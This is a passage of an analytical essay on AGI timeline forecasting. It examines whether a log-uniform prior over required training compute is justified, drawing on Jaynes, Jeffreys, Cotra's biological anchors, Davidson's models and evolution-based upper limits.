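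To compare such a curve with the other priors, we have to cut it off at 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP and scale up what remains. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* similarly adjusts the lower end of its estimated distribution for the computation needed, because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

Suppose the bell curve is centered on 10^34 FLOP, the middle of the range in OOMs, with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. The median wait is 14 years, as with the log-uniform prior, but the probability of AGI within ten years falls from 36 to 25 percent, and the probability of AGI within two years falls from 7.1 to 1.3 percent. The bell curve puts 70 percent of the probability in the middle six OOMs, where the log-uniform prior puts 43 percent. Choosing the bell curve therefore means claiming that C is probably not near either end of the range, and a forecaster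 with no evidence about C has no basis for that claim.

The width of the log-normal also matters. With the same center, a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs gives a 9 percent probability of AGI within ten years, while one of 7 OOMs gives 34 percent. A wider curve is flatter across the range, so a very wide log-normal is nearly the same as a log-uniform prior, which gives 36 percent. A narrower one needs some argument for its width.

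The center matters more, and forecasters disagree about it. A critic in the 2023 discussion thought the forecast assumed developers would train AI mainly to imitate humans, which the critic considered inefficient. They preferred a most likely value of roughly 10^29 FLOP, about 4 OOMs above GPT-4. The forecaster replied that the published distribution was an upper bound, and that 10^32 already included a downward adjustment of a few OOMs. *GATE* bases its central estimate of 10^36.5 FLOP and its range of 10^33 to 10^41 on Cotra's report.

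If we put each of these centers into the running example with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the probability of AGI within ten years is 79 percent for 10^29, 48 percent for 10^32 and 7 percent for 10^36.5. These figures show how much the result depends on the center, but they are not the forecasters' own predictions, because the example ignores better algorithms and uses the same standard deviation for every center. Forecasters justify these centers with arguments about training methods and biological anchors, so anyone who adopts one of the centers is no longer starting from ignorance.

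A wide spread can also make an estimate based on an analogy look more cautious than it is. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the computing power needed to run an AGI, rather than train one. Their "best anchor" is the human brain, which they put at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. Because they are very uncertain, they give an 80 percent probability that AGI will need an amount within 4 OOMs of this. On a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 OOMs.

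The 80 percent band spans eight OOMs, but it still excludes the 10^15 FLOP per second that Cotra used for the brain, which is 5 or 6 OOMs below their estimate. Two forecasters who use the same analogy and the same width could still disagree by more than either band allows if they measure the brain differently.

### How the other inputs compare

The choice of variable doesn't always matter this much. Switching from log C to log log C raises the probability of AGI within ten years by only 5 percentage points. Under the log-uniform prior, increasing the frontier's assumed growth from 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs a year, the rate Epoch AI measures, raises the probability by 14 points, from 36 to 50 percent. Starting from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27 lowers it by about 2 points.

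But switching from log C to C reduces the same probability to one in a billion, and the faster growth rate raises it only to one in ten million. Switching to 1/C makes AGI within ten years almost certain at either growth rate. In these examples, the choice between C and 1/C changes the forecast more than any change to the frontier, its growth rate or the center of a bell curve.

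## The case for the log-uniform prior

A log-uniform prior avoids the near-certainties that come from spreading probability evenly over C or 1/C, but being more moderate doesn't make it correct. Its defenders need a reason to spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude instead. The best-known reason starts from the fact that the FLOP is an arbitrary unit.

### Changing the unit

Researchers sometimes measure training computation in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is the work a computer running at 10^15 FLOP per second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Suppose one forecaster has to guess C in FLOP and another in petaFLOP-days, and neither has any idea how large the unit is or how much computation AGI takes. They have the same information, so it seems they should give the same probability to the answer, in their own unit, being between 1 and 10. A prior that meets this requirement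 for every unit is scale-invariant.

In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes worked out which density meets it. Let p(c) be the density of C in FLOP. If one FLOP equals a of some new unit, the same amount of computation is aC in that unit. By the change-of-variable formula, its density is

q(c) = p(c/a) / a.

Scale invariance requires p and q to be the same function, so for every c and every a,

p(c) = p(c/a) / a.

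We can choose any value for a, so let a equal c. Then c/a is 1, and

p(c) = p(1) / c.

Since p(1) is a constant, the density must be proportional to 1/C, which makes the prior log-uniform. The same derivation applies to a rate per year, since converting it to a rate per month divides it by twelve.

An even spread over C fails this test, because a change of units leaves the density flat but changes its height. Without endpoints, a flat density gives the range from 1 to 10 petaFLOP-days 8.64 × 10^19 times as much weight as the range from 1 to 10 FLOP, because the first range is that much wider. A density proportional to 1/C gives the two ranges equal weight.

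A critic can reply that the height of a density without endpoints means nothing, since only the relative probabilities of ranges matter. Two forecasters with flat densities in different units agree on all of these relative probabilities. Both think, for example, that a number between 10 and 20 is ten times as likely as one between 1 and 2. By this looser standard, every density proportional to C^(−k) counts as scale-invariant, because a change of unit multiplies it everywhere by the same factor, a^(k−1). Scale invariance then narrows the choice to this family, but we need another argument to pick k = 1.

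### Powers, sums and logarithms

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued for the log-uniform prior in *Theory of Probability* (1939). Some scientists described the spread of measurement errors by the standard deviation, and others by a measure of precision proportional to 1 divided by the standard deviation. Jeffreys wanted a prior that would give both groups the same answers.

Let u = C^m for some power m. Then log u = m × log C, so going from C to u only stretches or flips the logarithmic scale, and a density that is flat on that scale stays flat. More generally, if the density of C is proportional to C^(−k), the change-of-variable formula makes the density of u proportional to u^(−j), where

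j = 1 + (k − 1)/m.

The exponents j and k are equal for every m only when k = 1. So even by the looser standard, only the log-uniform prior keeps its form both when the unit changes and when the variable is raised to a power.

The log-uniform prior resolves some older puzzles. Suppose van Fraassen's factory makes cubes with edges between 1/2 and 2 centimeters. The prior gives a 50 percent probability that the edge is at most 1 centimeter, whether we apply it to edges, areas or volumes. In the wine and water puzzle, it gives an 82 percent probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water, whether we use the ratio of wine to water or of water to wine.

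The number of FLOP, the number of AGIs per unit of computation and the number of parameters are also at least roughly proportional to powers of one another. Spreading probability evenly over the three variables themselves gave very different forecasts, but spreading it evenly over the orders of magnitude of any of them gives the same 36 percent chance of AGI within ten years.

Adding a constant does change the answer. If we apply a log-uniform prior to the share of the glass that is wine, the 82 percent becomes 89 percent, because turning a ratio into a share involves adding 1. A forecaster could also ask how much more computation AGI needs than the largest run so far. If this extra amount lies between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, and each of the 17 OOMs is equally likely, the probability of AGI within ten years is 47 percent instead of 36 percent. Taking a logarithm also changes the answer, as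 with log log C.

The result therefore depends on which changes of variable we consider harmless. By the looser standard, a flat density stays flat when we change the unit or add a constant, and a log-uniform density stays log-uniform when we change the unit or raise the variable to a power. No density keeps its form under all three changes. For C, allowing powers seems better than allowing added constants. Computation has a natural zero, unlike calendar dates, so everyone who counts it starts from the same point. Researchers also tend to relate computation, model size and performance by power laws. But these are facts about computation and AI, so a forecaster who relies on them is not starting from ignorance alone.

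### Indifference between problems

Jaynes saw scale invariance as one case of a general method. He proposed treating equivalent problems alike, rather than treating the possible values of a quantity alike. If our information doesn't distinguish between two problems, we should assign the same probabilities in both. We therefore find the transformations that produce an equivalent problem, then look for a distribution that they all leave unchanged. Jaynes called this the method of transformation groups, because mathematicians call such a set of transformations a group.

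In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes applied it to Bertrand's chord problem. In his version, someone tosses straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, from too far away to aim. Bertrand's question doesn't specify which way the thrower faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies, so Jaynes argued that the answer can't depend on any of these.

Rotating the circle must make no difference, so the distribution can depend only on the chord's distance from the center. The circle's size must make no difference either. If we draw a smaller circle inside the first, with the same center, the straws that cross each circle should produce the same distribution of chords relative to that circle's size. For a circle of radius 1, this means the probability that a chord passes within a distance d of the center is d^q, for some positive number q. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random satisfies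 this, with q = 2, but choosing its ends at random does not.

Finally, suppose we move the circle slightly while the straws stay where they are. The same straws now make different chords, but the distribution should not change. Only q = 1 meets this condition. The chord's distance from the center then has a flat density, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side with probability 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by throwing broom straws onto a circle five inches across. The chords from 128 successful throws closely fit the predicted distribution.

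Invariance under a change of size leaves a family of power laws, as invariance under a change of unit did for C, so a further symmetry is needed to select one. For the chord, that symmetry is a change of position, which makes sense for someone who can't aim, but for C it is raising to a power, which has no such physical basis.

In a 2015 reply to Jaynes, Drory objects more broadly that the same symmetries can produce each of Bertrand's three answers, because the way a rotation or a change of size or position applies depends on how one selects the chord. He also describes a simple experiment whose result fits a symmetry argument but is not Jaynes's 1/2. On this view, the method is useful for finding a distribution once we have specified a procedure, but we cannot use it to choose the procedure.

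What we know about C already includes its scale, and this is a problem for a defender of Jaynes, who could reply that we only have to look at what the problem leaves unsaid. A forecaster knows that the largest training runs use about 10^27 FLOP and have not produced AGI. If someone replaced "FLOP" with "petaFLOP-days" in everything the forecaster had read, without changing the numbers, the largest run would become almost 10^47 FLOP, and the forecaster would notice immediately. The original and rescaled problems are equivalent only for someone who doesn't know how large a FLOP is compared with present training runs, and no actual forecaster is in that position. Jaynes would accept this, since in his method new information can break a symmetry and so change the prior.

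### Rules that need a statistical model

Statisticians also have rules for constructing a prior that give the same distribution whichever variable we start from. These might seem to be exactly what a forecaster of C needs. Jeffreys published the best known of them in 1946. It uses Fisher information, which measures how well data can distinguish an unknown number from values close to it. To calculate it for an unknown θ, we take the logarithm of the probability of the data, find how fast this changes as θ changes, and average the square of that rate over the data we might see. Writing I(θ) for the result, Jeffreys's rule is

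p(θ) ∝ √I(θ).

Suppose someone describes the same unknown by another variable, φ. A rate of change with respect to φ is the rate with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Fisher information averages the square of this rate, so I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)². Taking square roots gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|,

which has the same form as the change-of-variable formula. Two people who apply the rule to different variables therefore end up with the same distribution.

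However, the rule requires a statistical model, which gives the probability of each possible set of data for each value of the unknown. The prior depends on this model, so it can change even when our knowledge of the unknown stays the same. Let θ be the probability that a bent coin lands heads. If we plan to throw it a fixed number of times, the rule makes the density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). If we plan to throw it until the first head appears, the density is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), which puts far more weight on coins that rarely land heads.

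To apply Jeffreys's rule to C, we have to choose a model of the errors in estimates of C, and this amounts to choosing the variable. Suppose researchers could make noisy estimates of C. If the typical error is the same number of OOMs whatever C is, the rule gives a log-uniform prior. If the typical error is the same number of FLOP, the rule gives an even spread over C. If the typical error is the same when measured in 1/C, the number of AGIs per unit of computation, the rule gives an even spread over 1/C.

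The most realistic way to measure the error in a compute estimate is in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Nobody expects to estimate a requirement near 10^41 FLOP to within 10^27 FLOP, and the biological anchors differ by whole OOMs. This is a decent argument for the log-uniform prior, but it comes from experience with such estimates rather than from ignorance alone.

Training runs provide another kind of data, since each either produces AGI or doesn't. In the running example, a run succeeds exactly when it uses at least C, so the probability of success jumps from 0 to 1 at C. The rate of change that defines Fisher information is zero on either side of the jump and doesn't exist at the jump, so Jeffreys's rule gives no usable prior.

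We could assume instead that the chance of success rises gradually as a run approaches and passes C. The rule then concentrates probability around the size of the run that developers plan to do, because a run's outcome is most informative about values of C close to the run's size. Two people with the same knowledge would expect C to be near 10^28 FLOP if they planned a run of that size and near 10^35 FLOP if they planned a run of that size, so the resulting prior doesn't express ignorance about C.

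Reference priors, which José-Miguel Bernardo introduced in 1979 and later developed with James Berger, have the same limitation. A reference prior is the prior for which we would expect data from many repetitions of an experiment to change our beliefs the most. This method also gives the same distribution for every choice of variable, and for a single unknown in a well-behaved model it agrees with Jeffreys's rule. But it depends on the experiment, and for C we would first have to choose one.

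### A rule of thumb for algorithms

Some forecasters defend the log-uniform prior as a good practical guess, without deriving it from symmetry. A debate about this followed Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), which answered Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's report. Yudkowsky had put evolution at 10^43 operations, a hundred times Cotra's figure. Karnofsky again defended the evolution estimate only as a rough upper limit, because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

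One commenter objected that evolution and human researchers search for intelligent designs in such different ways that the amount of computation evolution used may reveal little about how much researchers will need. Karnofsky replied that this difference doesn't undermine the guess that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did. That may be right, but the guess only sets an upper limit on C, and we still need to know how to spread the probability below that limit.

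Another commenter asked what would change if the figure for evolution had been 10^60 instead of 10^43. A defender of the limit answered that each OOM would get a different probability, since 20 OOMs between present training runs and the limit would get about 5 percent each, while 40 would get about 2.5 percent each. The critic was surprised, and asked whether this was meant to apply to algorithms in general, so that if a known method solves a problem with Y times today's computation, there is a 50 percent chance that a related method needs only √Y times today's computation.

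The defender accepted something close to a log-uniform prior. On this view, if 10^43 FLOP would be enough for a task and 10^23 would not, we should initially guess that 10^33 has a 50 percent chance of being enough, because 10^33 is the median of a log-uniform prior between those limits.

The critic mainly objected that small and large reductions in compute come from different sources. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster by improving its details. Making it 10^10 times faster usually requires a different class of algorithm, and the compute the old one needed is then no longer a guide to what the new one needs. The critic thought that knowing brute-force evolution takes 10^43 operations is no more informative about whether some other method could work with 10^30 than knowing it takes 10^70 would be.

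The defender replied that reductions as large as from 10^40 steps to 10^30 seem routine for traditional algorithms, such as those for network problems, when the inputs are very large. For example, if one algorithm takes n^4 steps on an input of size n and another takes n^3, an input of size 10^10 takes the first 10^40 steps and the second 10^30. The faster algorithm often closely resembles the slower one. The defender added that the running time of one algorithm is often informative even about a very different one, but admitted having much less data on machine learning.

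This reply answers the claim that large savings are miraculous by showing that they happen, but it doesn't show that they are spread evenly over OOMs. To test that, we would need a collection of problems that people first solved by brute force, with a record of how much computation the best later methods saved, and neither commenter offered one.

The critic also asked whether the rule implied a 20 percent chance of AGI from the next four OOMs. The defender called this a fine estimate if one considered nothing else. The largest training runs have since covered those four OOMs, growing from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP. If none of them reached C, that is hardly evidence against the rule, because this outcome had an 80 percent chance under the rule. With the upper limit still at 10^43, the median is now 10^35.

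The defender conceded that if 2^(2^100) FLOP would be enough and 2^(2^10) would not, they would choose a median nearer to 2^(2^50) than to 2^(2^99). The log-uniform median is almost exactly 2^(2^99), because its exponent is the average of 2^10 and 2^100, and 2^10 is negligible. An even spread over log log C gives a median near 2^(2^50). So the defender's rule of thumb uses a different variable when the range is wide enough, and the defender gave no general principle for when to switch.

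Another of the defender's remarks suggests that the switch begins well before such extremes. The defender said that an unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31, just as it is more likely to lie between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31. The first two ranges each cover five OOMs, so a log-uniform prior that includes both gives them the same probability. An even spread over log log C makes the lower one about twice as likely. The difference matters little in the running example, but it shows that even the rule's defender did not always give every OOM the same probability.

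The defender recommended the rule for numbers in general, including the least computation a task takes with one particular method and the least it takes with any method people could discover in a century. But we can't give both numbers the same log-uniform distribution. The second can never be larger than the first, so they can have the same distribution only if they are always equal, which would mean that a century of research could never find a method that needs less computation. The defender could answer that the rule is only a first guess, to revise once we notice how the numbers are related. This is sensible, but a forecaster then has to decide which number to apply the rule to first.

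There is some evidence that quantities tend to spread out on a logarithmic scale. In 1938 the physicist Frank Benford examined about 20,000 numbers from sources such as the areas of rivers and the populations of towns, and found that about 30 percent began with the digit 1. A log-uniform distribution over whole OOMs predicts this, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30. However, a bell curve over log C with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs predicts nearly the same percentage. Benford's result concerns how numbers spread out within each OOM, but a forecast of AGI depends on how probability is divided between OOMs.

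### A prior with an infinite total

Probabilities must add up to one. Between the endpoints L and H, the total weight of the density 1/C is

ln(H/L),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the running example this is about 32, or 2.3 for each of the 14 OOMs. To get probabilities, we divide each weight by the total. But if we remove the upper limit, there are infinitely many OOMs with a weight of 2.3 each, and the total is infinite. The same happens if we remove the lower limit, because there are infinitely many OOMs between zero and any positive number. Statisticians call a prior with an infinite total improper.

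No probability distribution is exactly scale-invariant. If a number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10 whatever unit it is measured in, then it is equally likely to lie in every order of magnitude. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity, so they cannot add up to 1.

The improper log-uniform prior makes C as likely to lie between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP as between 10^35 and 10^36. But it doesn't assign a probability to either range, so it gives no probability of AGI within ten years.

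Statisticians often use improper priors anyway, because data can produce a proper posterior. A single estimate of log C with a normally distributed error of about one OOM would be enough, since the posterior would be a bell curve around the estimate, with a total probability of one. But training runs so far have only ruled out values of C from below. A failed run of 10^27 FLOP rules out every value up to 10^27 but leaves infinitely many OOMs above it, so the total probability remains infinite however many runs fail.

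Jaynes recommended treating an improper prior as the limit of proper ones, which here means calculating the chance of AGI for a finite range and then letting the range grow. Starting at 10^27 FLOP, the chance of AGI within ten years is 5 divided by the number of OOMs in the range. This is 36 percent for 14 OOMs, 5 percent for 100 and 0.5 percent for 1,000. In the limit it is zero, as is the chance of AGI within a century or a millennium. A forecaster who sets no upper limit in order to remain ignorant must therefore be certain, for any given date, that AGI will not arrive by then.

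The log-uniform prior, with k = 1, needs both a lower and an upper limit, but some other priors need only one. When k is greater than 1, the total weight above 10^27 FLOP is finite, so an even spread over 1/C needs no upper limit. An even spread over C needs no lower limit, because the total weight below any upper limit is finite when k is less than 1.

Adding endpoints makes the prior proper but weakens the argument from units. Converting FLOP to petaFLOP-days also converts the endpoints, so an even spread over C between the old endpoints becomes an even spread between the new ones and gives the same forecast in either unit. Every prior in the family now passes the test, as it did under the looser standard.

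On a range with endpoints, wanting the same answers for C and its powers still favors a logarithmic scale, but not necessarily a flat density on it. We would also get the same answers for C, 1/C and √C if we always used a bell curve over log C, centered on the middle of the range, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the range's width in OOMs. But when a failed run rules out the lowest OOMs, the remaining bell curve is lopsided and differs from the one the same rule would give for the smaller range. A log-uniform prior avoids this problem because updating it gives the log-uniform prior for the smaller range. A forecaster who wants the answers to agree both across powers and after updating therefore has a good reason to choose it, but first has to choose the endpoints. For example, raising the upper limit from 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP lowers the chance of AGI within ten years from 36 to 15 percent.

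## Where the endpoints come from

The arguments for the log-uniform prior concern its shape between the endpoints and do not determine the endpoints. A forecaster can accept all of these arguments and still end the range at 10^33 FLOP or at 10^60. Forecasters usually base the endpoints on the computation done by a brain and by evolution, which are the analogies that an ignorance prior was meant to replace.

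### From a brain to evolution

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson forecast AGI mainly from how much time and effort people had already spent trying to build it, but he also described a log-uniform model over training computation. He called its lower endpoint brain debugging compute. It is based on the assumption that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to fix bugs and check that it works. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^21 FLOP in that time. The upper endpoint is Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for evolution.

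Davidson did not literally believe either hypothesis, and he admitted that using them departed somewhat from the spirit of his report. He included them because they led to conclusions broadly similar to those of his other methods.

A footnote in the copy on Open Philanthropy's website gives the arithmetic. An even spread over the range's 20 OOMs would give each 5 percent, but Davidson set aside 20 percent for the possibility that AGI needs more computation than evolution used, which leaves 4 percent for each OOM. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Davidson counted 2.7 OOMs as already passed without AGI, which rules out about 11 percent of the prior. GPT-3 used about 300 times brain debugging compute, which is closer to 2.5 OOMs, but the difference hardly affects the result. Spreading the lost 11 percent over the remaining possibilities raises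 each remaining OOM from 4 to about 4.5 percent.

He then estimated how many OOMs more computation than GPT-3 the largest training run would use by 2036. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, and he expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold. A $100 million run in 2036 would therefore use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3, or 3.3 OOMs more. At 4.5 percent per OOM, that gives a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036. A $100 billion run would use 6.3 OOMs more, which gives 28 percent in the footnote and 29 percent in the main text.

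### The same prior at today's frontier

Under Davidson's lower spending assumption, the frontier reaches about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2036. By Bhatia's estimate, GPT-6 Astra passed that level in 2026. The probability of AGI by 2036 was only 15 percent under the model, so if no run has yet produced AGI, that is not very surprising.

With the frontier at 10^27 FLOP, we have passed six of the 20 OOMs, which rules out the 24 percent of the prior assigned to them. Scaling the other 76 percent up to 100 gives each remaining OOM 4/76, or about 5.3 percent, so the next five hold about 26 percent. The figure in the running example is 36 percent because that example assigns no probability above 10^41.

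In this model, each failure makes success at the next OOM more likely. In the running example, the next OOM has a 1 in 14 chance of containing C. If it doesn't, the one after has a 1 in 13 chance, and by the time the frontier reaches 10^40 FLOP, the forecaster is certain that one more OOM will be enough. This makes sense only for someone who trusts the upper endpoint completely. Most people would start to doubt the endpoint after 13 OOMs without AGI. Davidson points out that his main method has the opposite effect, so that each failure makes success at the next OOM less likely.

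The probability that Davidson set aside allows for this doubt. It has already grown from 20 to 26 percent. If the frontier reached 10^40 without AGI, it would be 83 percent, leaving 17 percent for the last OOM below evolution. But the log-uniform rule does not determine how much to set aside. The next five OOMs would now hold 31 percent if Davidson had started with 10 percent, and 15 percent if he had started with 50 percent.

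The lower endpoint matters much less once the frontier has passed it. With Davidson's 20 percent set aside, lowering it to 10^15 FLOP gives the next five OOMs a 24 percent probability, and raising it to the lifetime anchor of 10^24 gives them 27 percent. With nothing set aside, the lower endpoint makes no difference, because updating always leaves the probability spread evenly between the frontier and the upper endpoint.

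### Moving the upper limit

In the running example, the frontier covers five OOMs in ten years. If the upper limit is 10^U FLOP, then

probability of AGI within ten years = 5 / (U − 27),

as long as U is at least 32. The median wait is U − 27 years, so every OOM added to the limit delays the median by a year.

| Upper limit on C (FLOP) | Probability of AGI within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
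| 10^33 | 83% | 6 years |
| 10^41 | 36% | 14 years |
| 10^50 | 22% | 23 years |
| 10^60 | 15% | 33 years |

Anyone who is sure that C is at most 10^41 must also be sure that it is at most 10^60. Both upper limits are then correct, but a log-uniform prior that uses 10^60 puts much less probability on the near future, which can make the forecast misleading. The forecaster therefore needs the lowest limit they can defend, and finding it takes knowledge about AI.

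### Whether evolution sets a limit

Karnofsky treats evolution's 10^41 FLOP as only a soft upper limit. On Cotra's projections, by 2100 developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Yet he puts the chance of transformative AI by then at only about two in three, and could sympathize with someone who said one in three. Developers might struggle to build suitable training data and environments, and AI might be unable to learn some tasks even from enormous amounts of trial and error. So one of the main defenders of the anchors as bounds gives about a one in three chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time developers can afford evolution's computation, whereas the running example gives that outcome no probability.

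Cotra's defense, which Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, is that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly take that route or a cheaper one. The first such system need not resemble anything in her report, but the defense does require that at least one of the routes whose cost she estimated would work.

Yudkowsky doubted that the calculation gives even a soft upper bound, because it assumes the design can produce human-level intelligence at all, which struck him as "not only tentative but probably false." He expected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender, given enough computation and decades of further innovation.

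Judging by what GPT-6 Astra can do, events since 2021 fit Karnofsky's view better than Yudkowsky's. The test is imperfect, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about an unchanged design and developers have changed their methods. Still, it is now hard to argue that the general approach stops producing gains just beyond GPT-3.

Yudkowsky's doubt about whether the design works applies mainly to Cotra's neural-network estimates, since evolution did produce intelligence. He objected to the evolution estimate because he thought it was far too high. He had dismissed a similar estimate in about 2006 as absurdly large, because the method's main appeal was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. Someone can agree with this and still accept 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit, but they should not then use a log-uniform prior that ends there. The median of that prior is 10^34 FLOP, halfway up the range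 in OOMs, and if the top is absurdly high, we have no reason to expect the halfway point to be about right.

### How much computation evolution used

Even people who accept evolution as a limit disagree about the number. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the criticisms of Cotra's figure and their effects on it.

Cotra counted only the activity of nervous systems, but animals also need a world to evolve in, and a computer would have to simulate it. Nuño Sempere estimated that this would add something like 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or possibly more, which is negligible next to 10^41. A blogger called meanderingmoose instead considered simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules, which would take about 10^60 FLOP. The two estimates differ by at least 30 OOMs because they rest on different assumptions about how much detail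 evolution needs.

Ege Erdil avoided this question by starting from energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Applying this minimum to all the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun gives an upper limit of 10^45 FLOP, no matter how detailed the simulation is. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this limit too high, because most of that energy was not used so efficiently. They replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and then with that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. These results are close to Cotra's but not independent of her method, because converting a brain's energy use into FLOP requires an estimate of how many FLOP a brain does.

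Erdil also raised the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. We could only ask this question on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here does not tell us how often evolution would produce it. If most attempts fail, developers might have to rerun evolution many times. Ahuja and Schmidt list this as an increase of up to 6 orders of magnitude, for a limit of up to 10^47 FLOP.

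In the running example, most of these changes to the upper limit have a moderate effect on the forecast. The probability of AGI within ten years is 38 percent with a limit of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, 28 percent with 10^45 and 25 percent with 10^47. Only the limit from the molecular simulation changes the forecast drastically, lowering it to 15 percent. An advantage of the log-uniform prior is that it is much less sensitive to the upper limit than an even spread over C, under which raising the limit from 10^41 to 10^47 would make AGI within ten years a million times less likely.

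Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to estimate the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up after about 15 hours. They realized that the estimate would rest only on speculation about what might have been enough, rather than on what evolution actually took. They distinguish the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to get the same result with modern technology. Only the second puts a limit on C, but natural history gives evidence mainly about the first.

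### One even spread or a curve for each method

One can also accept both endpoints but question the even spread between them. This objection came up in the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. The post argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AGI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated designs even where simple ones would do. Kokotajlo compares AI to flight. People built working airplanes at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio, although they still understood little about how birds fly. The corresponding milestone for AI is a neural network the size of a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

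In the comments, one participant proposed spreading probability evenly over the 17 OOMs between this milestone and evolution. A critic objected that if the upper endpoint is the compute needed for brute-force evolution, the probability that this method succeeds should form a bell curve around that amount. Evolving intelligence from scratch with only 10 to 100 simulated agents has a chance close to zero, but an even spread gives every OOM a few percent. Lower values of C should get probability only from other methods that might work there.

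The proposer agreed about brute-force evolution, and described the even spread as a first guess at the distribution across all strategies, including evolution. It would be better to list the strategies and give each its own bell curve, roughly as Cotra did. But the proposer said the resulting distribution is also untrustworthy if the list might be incomplete.

Leaving a method off the list can change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to four bell curves over log C, centered on Cotra's three neural-network estimates (10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP) and on evolution (10^41), each with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. After ruling out values below 10^27, the probability that C is at most 10^32 is 28 percent. If the forecaster has overlooked a method that needs less compute, with a curve centered on 10^29, adding it with the same weight as the others raises the probability to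 39 percent. The even spread gives 36 percent without any list of methods.

The critic is right that no single method has an even chance of working at every scale. An even spread makes sense only as a summary of many methods, most of them unknown, whose compute requirements happen to be scattered evenly over the orders of magnitude. The proposer chose the spread's starting point because the largest training runs had roughly reached the brain-and-lifetime milestone, which seemed "a pretty relevant milestone." So both endpoints were biological anchors.

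### Later models with the same endpoints

Cotra's figures are also used in models that don't make their own estimates of what a brain or evolution computes. One is Davidson's later model of how quickly AI might go from doing a few jobs to doing all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model takes its requirement for human-level AI, about 10^35 FLOP, from Cotra's report and works backwards to estimate when AI could do 20 percent of jobs.

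*GATE* also takes its training requirement from Cotra's report. It measures the requirement in effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since the start of 2025. Users of the interactive version can set the requirement only between 10^33 and 10^41 FLOP, so someone who thinks the anchors are worthless and 10^30 would be enough cannot enter that number.

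The requirement, and so the assumption about evolution behind it, also affects when more capable AI starts to change the economy in GATE before AGI. AI in the model starts to automate new tasks at a fixed fraction of the distance, in OOMs, between the largest run at the start of 2025 and the full requirement. That point is about 10^30.6 FLOP with the default requirement of 10^36.5, about 10^29 with a requirement of 10^33, and about 10^32.6 with a requirement of 10^41.

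If a forecaster used GATE's range as the endpoints of a log-uniform prior in the running example, the probability of AGI within ten years would be zero. The frontier would reach only 10^32 FLOP by then, which is below the lower endpoint, so the choice of upper endpoint would make no difference. Better algorithms would bring the date of AGI forward, since GATE counts effective compute.

### Endpoints without biology

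The frontier, meaning the computation used by today's largest runs, is the best candidate for a lower endpoint that doesn't depend on biology, and the running example uses it. It is a lower limit only for present methods, since a future method could conceivably produce AGI with less computation.

An upper endpoint is harder to find. We could use the compute needed by the crudest method that is certain to work. In his essay on Cotra's report, Scott Alexander points out that evolution is not the crudest method available. If all else failed, we could run AIXI, a theoretical design that is guaranteed to perform extremely well but needs infinite computation. Without a finite upper endpoint, the log-uniform prior gives AGI no chance of arriving by any date. To choose one, we need a reason to think that researchers can do better than AIXI, and evolution is the usual reason.

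Physics limits how much computation anyone can do, because chips turn energy into heat. GATE puts the limit at about 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year. This is the highest efficiency the present type of chip could reach, about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, multiplied by one percent of the energy the Earth gives off in a year. With less efficient chips and only the energy people use today, the limit falls to 8.6 × 10^34. With more efficient chips and all of the Earth's energy, it rises to 5 × 10^41. If the upper limit on C is a year of computation at each of these rates, the running example gives a 44 percent chance of AGI within ten years for the central figure, 63 percent for the lowest and 34 percent for the highest.

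This calculation doesn't involve brains or nematodes, but it only gives a limit on how much people can compute, and AGI might need more than that. To treat that limit as an upper limit on C, we have to assume that AGI is achievable with the energy available on Earth. The obvious reason to believe this is that intelligence has already evolved here, which is again the evolution analogy.

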